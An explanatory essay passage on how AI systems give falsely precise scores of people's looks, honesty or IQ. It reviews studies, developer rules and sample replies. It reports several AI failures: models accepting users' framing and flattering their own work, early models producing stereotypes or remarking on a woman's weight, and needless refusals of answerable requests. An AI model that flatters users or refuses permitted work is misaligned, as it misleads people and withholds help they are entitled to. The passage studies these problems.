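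Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a score is informative. If 70% of applicants would do well in a job, a tool that gave every applicant a 70% chance would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

### When a chatbot says it isn't sure

Chatbots can express doubt in ordinary language. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight right. For some of them, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for others, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

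| What participants saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without expressions of doubt | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" on half of the answers | 73% | 90% | 48% |
| "It's not clear, but…" on half of the answers | 68% | 89% | 40% |
| No AI answers | 74% | 78% | 65% |

The phrase "I'm not sure" raised overall accuracy significantly, while the gain from the impersonal phrases could have been due to chance. On the questions the AI got wrong, participants who never saw its answers were right 65% of the time. Seeing the answers cut that to 33%, and adding "I'm not sure" raised it to 48%, recovering just under half of the loss.

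The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the phrase gave no clue to which answers were wrong. It probably helped by encouraging people to check. In the group that saw "I'm not sure", participants reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that didn't. Accuracy improved because people replaced bad answers with good ones. Someone who reads "I'm not sure, but I'd give your face a 7.8" may become more cautious, but can't look up the right number. The sentence also implies that a right number exists and that the chatbot is only unsure what it is, so it doesn't question whether rating a face this way is valid.

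Companies may be reluctant to make their chatbots express doubt. Participants who saw "I'm not sure" were less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25), although they considered it about as trustworthy as the others did. A few participants thought the system expressed doubt to avoid liability or to seem more human. Users who see a standard warning on every answer might think the same.

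The wording used to express confidence strongly affects how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 16% when it admitted some uncertainty and then offered a guess, 52% when it opened with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% when it opened with "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences mean little. But the gap between "not sure" and "pretty sure" is far too large to be chance.

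Phrases that express confidence or doubt are useful only if they match the model's accuracy. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which neither kind of phrase was a good guide to whether a language model was right. When the wording doesn't match accuracy, adding "I'm pretty sure" to a judgment of a person's honesty is worse than giving no indication of confidence.

### Telling users about a system's limits

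Another approach is to explain a system's weaknesses before people use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK who had no medical training. Each person judged 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. Each assessment included a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a separate score for its reliability, and a map of the parts of the image that influenced it.

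The researchers compared five introductions. Four gave participants no examples, confident examples, unconfident examples or one of each. The fifth also showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the AI's assessment of the same lesion. Only this disclosure reliably affected how closely people's trust in individual assessments matched the system's performance.

The introduction mattered much less than which 15 cases a participant saw. Participants also did not get better at judging the system as they went on. They were never told the correct diagnoses, so this fits the finding by Jones and colleagues on the need for feedback.

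A face-scoring app could make the same kind of disclosure by showing users how much a score changes when they darken the photo. This would reveal that the score is unstable and give users reason to doubt the number. But an honesty score that stayed the same in any light would still not measure honesty.

Showing people how a system works can also shift their trust in unhelpful ways. Springer and Whittaker studied a mood gauge that estimated emotion from the words people typed, with an average error of about 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100. One version showed only the gauge, while the other also coloured each word by how positive or negative the system rated it.

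The colours reassured people who thought the gauge was behaving unexpectedly, because they could now see a reason for its readings. But the colours made people who already thought they understood the gauge less confident, because they drew attention to individual words it had got wrong. An explanation could therefore make someone more willing to accept a reading they had been right to find surprising.

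Explanations written by a chatbot carry a similar risk. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check answers that an AI had extracted from articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. People who saw an AI-written explanation relied on the answers more and noticed fewer errors. Those who saw relevant passages from the article judged the answers about as well as those who had the full text. A chatbot that justifies a score of 7.8 by mentioning a strong jawline and a warm smile gives the user an explanation but no independent evidence to check it against.

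### Rounder numbers and broader categories

Developers can also avoid false precision by showing fewer digits. Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022), in *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, gave 1,300 people news extracts with either exact numbers, such as 41,282, or round ones, such as 40,000. They asked participants to recall the numbers and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the exact figure, whichever version the participant had read. People who had seen the round numbers were over 20 percentage points more likely to be correct.

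Rounding a valid measurement can therefore make it more useful and more honest. Rounding probably helps less with face scores, since 6.3 is already easy to remember, and making an invalid score more memorable has no benefit. The experiment also tested memory and estimation rather than trust, so it doesn't show that people would believe a 6 any less than a 6.3.

A developer can go further and replace the number with a category. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) studied how to choose the boundary between categories. They asked 150 loan specialists to approve or reject applications, with a bonus for each correct decision. Some had no AI help, some saw an AI's probability score, and the rest learned only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

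The 50% threshold produced the most accurate decisions, as the researchers' theory had predicted. Accuracy was 4 percentage points higher than with the full score and 6 points higher than without AI. Specialists using the threshold also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the full score.

Less information can help because people don't always use a detailed score well. Suppose a loan officer should approve anyone with a score above 50%, but she distrusts the AI and approves only those above 65%, wrongly rejecting everyone in between. If the AI tells her only that an applicant is above 50%, she can't distinguish a score of 55% from one of 90%. She knows that the group as a whole is likely to repay, so she approves them all.

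This method improves decisions by getting people to follow a good score more consistently. It worked when the AI's score predicted repayment and the specialists had no useful information beyond it. If the score had been unrelated to repayment, following it more consistently would not have helped them and could have led them to overlook better evidence. The threshold also came from the decision the specialists had to make, whereas an app's choice to call scores above 7 "high" usually has no such basis.

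### Do "high" and "low" hide the same fault?

If a trustworthiness score is invalid, the label "high trustworthiness" is as unsupported as a score of 7.3, because replacing a hundred possible scores with three categories adds no information about anyone's trustworthiness.

The objection is weaker for a valid but imprecise measurement, because a broad category implies less precision than a decimal. But labels can be unstable near the boundary between categories. Suppose the hypothetical app with a standard error of 0.95 points labels any score of 7 or more "high". A boy whose scores average 6.3 over many selfies would get the label "high" about 23% of the time. If he took two selfies, he would get two different labels about 35% of the time (2 × 0.23 × 0.77). He could mistake a random change of a few tenths of a point for a change in kind.

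Developers can reduce this problem by giving scores near each boundary a label such as "too close to call". They can also use categories only for decisions that require them, such as whether to approve a loan. Someone who is curious about his looks has no decision to make, so he would learn more from a rounded score with a realistic range than from a category.

### What a warning about validity would have to say

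A range, a confidence figure or a rounded score can correct the impression that an imprecise measurement is exact. If the score doesn't measure the trait at all, a warning has to address that directly, for example with "We have no evidence that a photo shows how honest someone is." Users can take a vaguer warning, such as "This score may be inaccurate", to mean that the true score is a little higher or lower.

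There is little evidence on how people respond to a plain statement about a score's validity when it appears next to the score. Van der Bles and colleagues tested how people respond to doubt about a number's value, and left doubt about the quality of the underlying evidence to future research. Verbal warnings lowered trust much more than ranges did in their experiments, so a plain statement about validity might work better than a margin of error. But people still had some trust after those warnings, and in this case no trust would be warranted.

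An app that warns it has no evidence that a photo shows honesty contradicts itself by printing an honesty score of 7.3 beside the warning. A user may assume that the developers would not show a number they considered meaningless, and so treat the warning as a legal formality. Even a user who believes the warning can still remember the 7.3 and compare it with a friend's 6.8. The app can avoid both problems by not giving a score.

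## How should a model answer when no valid measurement exists?

When no valid measurement exists, a model should decline to give a number, explain why the number would mean nothing, and offer whatever the photo or text does support. The explanation matters because a user who gets only a refusal may still believe that a score exists and the model is hiding it.

### A question that assumes too much

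The request "Score my honesty from this photo" has a right answer only if a photo can show how honest someone is. Philosophers call this kind of assumption a presupposition. A standard example is the question "Have you stopped cheating at cards?" Someone who has never cheated would seem to admit cheating by answering either yes or no, so he has to reject the question.

Denying a statement usually leaves its presupposition in place. "Your honesty score is 7.3" and "Your honesty score isn't 7.3" both presuppose that the person has an honesty score. So do "about 7", "7.3 ± 0.4" and "I'm not sure, but I'd say 7". This is why hedges and ranges do little to show that a score is invalid.

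A refusal can also leave in place the assumption that a valid rating exists. One of the models that Grandas and colleagues tested declined to rate faces and called such ratings potentially harmful. A harmful rating can still be accurate, so the fifteen-year-old might conclude that the model had worked out his score and was sparing his feelings. He would have less reason to think so if the model explained that any number it gave wouldn't tell him how people see him.

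Models often accept assumptions that they should question. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini more than 8,000 prompts. These asked for personal advice, described conflicts in which other people had judged the writer to be in the wrong, or expressed views or assumptions that might need challenging. With no special instructions, the model accepted the user's framing in 50% of its replies. This fell to 20% when the researchers told it to put accuracy before agreement.

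These percentages are approximate because another model, GPT-4o, did the judging. The prompts also weren't requests for scores. But the instruction barely changed the model's results on a test of general knowledge (53% correct, versus 54%). The model apparently had the information it needed to question many of the assumptions it had accepted, and a few sentences from a developer were enough to make it do so.

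### What developers ask of their models

In 2023, OpenAI made the released version of GPT-4V, an early model that could take images, refuse some of these requests. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on the model, calls an inference "ungrounded" if the information from the user doesn't justify it, as with "who is more dangerous?" or "what job does she have?" asked about a picture of a person. Early versions of the model often produced stereotypes when testers made them choose between several options and then explain the choice. OpenAI described refusing such questions about people as a conservative approach and hoped to allow more answers in low-risk contexts later.

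OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) says the model should refuse to infer things about a speaker that audio alone can't determine, such as intelligence, personality or attractiveness. It should hedge its answer when audio could plausibly determine something sensitive, such as an accent. OpenAI's sample answer is "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent."

On OpenAI's own test, an early version of the model handled 60% of these requests correctly, and the released version handled 84%. The remaining 16% could include both scores for intelligence and needless refusals to discuss an accent, which are opposite mistakes. OpenAI measured the two kinds of mistake separately when it tested whether the model would identify speakers. The released model refused 98% of the requests it should have refused but answered only 83% of those it should have answered, such as requests to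 name the source of a famous quotation.

More recent rules put less emphasis on refusing. OpenAI says in its GPT-5 report that developers have traditionally trained models either to be as helpful as possible or to refuse outright. Its *Model Release Notes* record a September 2025 change to "safe completion", which the company expects to make answers near safety boundaries more helpful and transparent.

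OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes an example that applies well to scoring people. A user uploads a blurry picture of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI counts both "I can't answer that" and a guess of ibuprofen as violations. The model should say that it can't make out the label and ask for the name of the medication.

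The October 2025 version also prohibits white lies and flattery, and counts deliberately withholding important information as lying. In August 2026, OpenAI revised the document to clarify how models should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Its section on honesty has no specific rule about scoring people, but the general rules there apply. Claude should not convey more confidence than it has, or create false impressions through "misleading implicature", where a listener reasonably infers something false from the way a statement is phrased. Since people often infer knowledge from an exact figure, a 7.3 could break this rule even if the model never claimed to have measured anything. Anthropic also rules out deliberately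 vague answers that placate people, such as telling the boy that everyone is beautiful in their own way.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot can predict anything, because the context makes clear that it is describing a practice. By the same reasoning, Claude could explain what Victorian face readers thought a high forehead meant. An honesty score is different because someone who uploads his own photo and asks for one probably wants to learn about himself, and research on the Barnum effect shows how readily people take such verdicts as fact.

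These rules may protect users least in apps that specialise in scores. OpenAI lets developers use explicit instructions to override the default against misleading users, although using the results to mislead people may break its usage policies. Anthropic doesn't let businesses instruct Claude to give false information that could deceive a user, but an app's owner could argue that a face score is only an opinion. A developer can also stop most refusals with a short instruction, as Grandas and colleagues did.

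The documents also describe how the companies want their models to behave, which may differ from how the models do behave. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call OpenAI's document a "north star" and write that the company is still bringing its systems closer to it.

### When no answer is better than a guess

Researchers say a model abstains when it declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge to do so. OpenAI ranks the outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Whether a model should guess therefore depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do.

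Suppose a right answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs c. If the model has a chance p of being right, a guess is worth p − (1 − p) × c on average. This is better than no answer when

p > c / (1 + c)

If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should guess only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a mistake does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80%.

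Suppose people's honesty scores follow a bell curve with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a photo carries no information about honesty. The model's best guess is 6 for everyone, which would be within half a point of the truth for about 26% of people. Guessing would then be better than giving no score only if the harm from a wrong score were less than about a third of the benefit from a right one.

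The formula doesn't work for "femininity: 58" because nobody has defined what would make 58 right, so p has no value. OpenAI's ranking has the same limit, because it sorts answers into right and wrong, and a score for an undefined trait is neither.

The formula also shows how developers can accidentally teach models to guess. If a test gives a point for each right answer and deducts nothing for wrong ones, c is 0, and a model gains by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. Users who rate answers by how satisfying they are may have a similar effect, because they can't tell whether the 7.8 they asked for is wrong.

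### Four checks before giving a number

A model, or the developer who writes its instructions, can decide what to do with a request by checking four things in order.

| Check | What to do if it fails | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Is the trait defined? | Ask what the user wants to know, or describe what is visible | "Femininity" from a selfie |
| Is there an outside standard to compare scores with? | Report likely opinions as opinions, or ask the user | A hidden mood that the user doesn't feel |
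| Does this input carry evidence of the trait? | Decline the number, say why and suggest better evidence | Honesty from a photo |
| Is the error small enough to be useful for one person? | Give a coarse estimate, or none if the range covers nearly everyone | IQ from past chats |

A trait is defined if someone can describe an observation that would show a score is too high or too low. An outside standard, such as a record of conduct or marks from trained teachers, provides that observation without relying on the model. For moods, the best standard is often the person's own report, so a model asked to score a user's mood should usually ask how the user feels.

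OpenAI's rule on ungrounded inference covers only whether the input carries evidence. Its list of things a voice can't reveal includes both eye colour and attractiveness. Eye colour is a fact that someone could check in person, but attractiveness depends on who is judging.

The error for one person depends on how well the model's scores correlate with the outside standard. By the calculation used earlier for personality scores, a correlation of 0.45 narrows the 95% range by only 11%. Halving the range requires a correlation of about 0.87. A developer who required a personal score to at least halve that range would therefore rule out every chatbot personality score described earlier.

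If a request fails several checks, the model should explain the first failure. For example, telling a user that her femininity score could be off by ten points implies that femininity has a definition and that a photo reveals it.

To measure a model's error, someone has to compare its earlier scores with the standard, and the developer has to give the model the result. The model can't work out its error by reasoning longer about a single photo. If either step is missing, the model should treat the last check as failed and give no margin of error, because an invented margin would also be false precision.

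Describing what is visible has risks too. When testers asked an early version of GPT-4V to advise a woman in a picture, it focused on her body weight, according to OpenAI. A description should stick to what the user asked about and not judge character or health from appearance.

### Four requests and possible replies

**A face out of 10.** This request passes the first three checks if the user specifies whose opinion counts, but it fails on error. If the boy asked how people at school would rate his selfie, a model could reply:

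> I can't give you a number that would mean much. AI ratings of faces tend to be higher than people's, and people disagree with each other a lot, so a 6 or an 8 from me wouldn't tell you how anyone at school sees you. The light is coming from above, which puts shadows under your eyes. Your smile looks relaxed, and many people would probably find it friendly. If this is for a profile picture, facing a window with the phone at eye level might help. Has something about your looks been bothering you?

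The reply presents "friendly" as other people's likely impression and makes no claim about his character. It ends with a question because some people who ask for a rating are in distress. Dayan writes that body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with a perceived flaw that disrupts daily life, affects about 2% of adults and 4.2% of young social media users, and typically begins in adolescence. If the boy said yes, the conversation should turn to that instead of his jawline.

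**Honesty from a photo.** This request passes the first two checks but fails the third, because the photo doesn't contain the evidence:

> A photo doesn't show how honest you are, so I don't have a score for you. Whether people think you look trustworthy would mostly depend on your expression. You'd learn more by thinking about what you did the last few times a lie would have helped you.

The words "good or bad" make it harder to read the reply as a polite way of hiding a low score.

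**IQ from past chats.** IQ has an established test to serve as the standard, and chats may contain some evidence of ability. But they are a skewed sample, since someone who asks for help with statistics every week may be good at everything else. Even the optimistic margin of error calculated earlier was too wide to be useful. The model could reply:

> I can't give you a meaningful IQ score from our chats. I don't know of good evidence that guesses like that match real test results, and our chats mostly show which subjects you wanted help with. A psychologist can give you a proper test. If you're wondering whether you could manage a particular course, I can set you some problems from it and go through your answers with you.

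If the model can't see earlier conversations, it should say that first. Otherwise the user may assume it read them all and found them uninformative.

**An essay against a rubric.** The rubric defines what the mark means, teachers' marks provide a standard, and the whole essay is available. If the developer has compared the model's marks with those of several teachers, and found that they usually fall within two points of each other, the model can give a coarse estimate:

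> I'd give this about 14 out of 20 on your rubric, and a teacher could reasonably give it anything from 12 to 16. The argument is clear and the sources are relevant. You lose most of the marks on counterarguments, because you raise an objection in the fourth paragraph and never answer it. Answering it would help more than polishing the style.

If nobody has made that comparison, the model should leave out the range and the total. It can still point to the sentences that meet or miss each criterion, and the student can check these.

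The student should also avoid mentioning that the essay is his. Naveed and Fain compared a model's feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems with and without the words "I wrote". With no special instructions, the feedback was more positive with those words in 79.5% of the comparisons that showed a difference. Telling the model to put accuracy first lowered the figure to 64.4%, still above the 50% or so expected if authorship had no effect.

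### Is it paternalistic to decline?

Refusing to discuss someone's face can deprive them of information that other people have. In 2023, blind and low-vision people tested an app that used GPT-4V to describe pictures, in a group that grew to 16,000. According to OpenAI, testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of people's faces, including their own, which sighted people can see in a mirror. OpenAI therefore planned to let the app describe faces without naming anyone.

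The comparison to a mirror is a good argument against refusing to describe faces, but it doesn't support scoring them, because a mirror gives no score. A model has no information about honesty from a photo, so it withholds nothing by declining to score it. Dayan found his app's advice about a sharper haircut, sunscreen and better posture helpful, and a model could give the same advice without a score like 6.9.

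The objection is stronger for attractiveness, because chatbots rank faces much as people do. If an adult has four pictures of himself and wants to know which one strangers would probably like best, a model could reasonably rank them and present the result as a guess about opinions. Refusing would be overcautious, and Anthropic tells Claude that an unhelpful answer is never automatically the safe choice. However, the evidence on ranking comes from pictures of different people and may not apply as well to four pictures of one man.

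### Would users just go to a worse app?

Some users who don't get a number from a chatbot will get one from an app that gives no explanation. Declining still reduces total harm if few enough of them switch. For example, if an app's score did twice as much harm as a chatbot's, fewer than half would have to switch. The actual share is uncertain, but a useful reply should lower it, because a boy who has just learned how to take a better profile picture has less reason to look elsewhere.

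Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether people could get the same thing elsewhere when it weighs possible harm. But Anthropic's honesty rules concern what Claude itself asserts, and an invented score doesn't become true because a worse app would also give one. The availability of other apps is therefore a better reason to make the reply helpful than to give the number.

### What if the user only wants some fun?

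Many people who ask for a score don't take it seriously, and a lecture on validity would be a poor response to a joke. Developers' rules allow playful answers. Anthropic applies its honesty rules only to sincere claims, so they don't cover statements that both sides know aren't the speaker's real view. OpenAI allows a model to invent government statistics for a satirical article, because the user doesn't expect them to be true. It also says a model should generally "roast" a user who asks for it, despite a default rule against abuse.

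A model can give a playful score if the user can't mistake it for a real one. If someone asks how his new hat would rate among pirates, "nine parrots out of ten" is a fine answer. But a score of 7.8 with separate marks for jawline and skin looks like the output of a face-scoring app, so the user could take it seriously even if he started out joking.

When the model can't tell whether a request is serious, it can consider whether the user would feel or act differently after a rating of 4 than after an 8. A teenager who asks for a "brutally honest" rating because he has a date on Friday probably would, so he needs a sincere answer even if he adds a laughing emoji.

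### What candour costs in approval

Users may like a candid model less. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one version to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and told two others to be more agreeable, one mildly and one strongly. The baseline version had no special instructions.

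| Average rating out of 5 | Accuracy-first version | Baseline | Gap after statistical adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.76 | 4.41 | 0.64 (0.39 to 0.90) |
| Trust | 3.73 | 4.26 | 0.52 (0.25 to 0.78) |

People also rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points less respectful than the baseline. But in a separate test where a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, it ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the baseline and 9% for the most agreeable version. Holding up under repeated pressure matters for scores because users who don't get a number will often ask again.

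Developers who use user ratings to choose between models therefore have a reason to avoid candour. But users still rated the accuracy-first version above the midpoint of the scale, and they did not rate the two agreeable versions significantly higher than the baseline.

The study also doesn't show that people dislike candour itself. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed, so Naveed and Fain can't tell which change lowered the ratings. If tone was the main cause, a warm reply that declines to give a score might lower ratings only slightly. The participants were also discussing politics, where disagreement challenges a person's opinions, whereas a model can decline to score someone's face without contradicting them.

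An answer that users approve of less can still help them, for example by making them less confident in a meaningless score they trusted too much. People became less confident in their opinions in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the baseline, although the evidence for a difference across the four versions was borderline (p = 0.056 after correction for multiple tests).

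### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act already bans some of these scores. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In other settings, organisations that use emotion recognition must generally tell the people exposed to it. The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so these rules don't cover a gauge that estimates mood from typed words. They also don't cover an app that scores only attractiveness, which isn't an emotion.

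The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools, to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems, including those used in hiring, and to August 2028 for others. Awareness alone may not change what a recruiter does, since the students in Skitka's cockpit experiment knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its errors.

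### Testing what users believe afterwards

Guo and Wolfe describe tests that measure how well models follow OpenAI's guidelines. Such a test can show that a model declined to score someone's honesty, but not whether the user understood why. A model could pass with a reply that leaves the user convinced that he has a low score.

A better test would also survey the users. Researchers could have volunteers upload their own photos and essays, then randomly assign each person to one of four models. One model would give a number for everything, one would give the same numbers with a warning, one would refuse without explanation, and one would follow the four checks. Afterwards, each person would rate from 0 to 100 how well an AI can judge honesty from a photo and how well it can mark an essay against a rubric.

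The main result would be the gap between users' trust ratings for the two tasks. In an invented example, users of the model that scores everything rate essay marking at 70 and honesty scoring at 65, a gap of 5. Users of the model that refuses everything might give 35 and 30, the same gap at a lower level of trust. If users of the model with the four checks gave 70 and 20, they would have learned which score to trust. Researchers would need about 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups on one of these ratings, if the standard deviation was 25.

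The researchers could then ask the people who got no honesty score what they think it would have been. Someone who answers "probably a 4" still believes the photo shows his honesty, even if the model worded its reply carefully. A week later, the researchers could ask whether he had uploaded the photo to another app, which would help show how many users switch when a chatbot declines.
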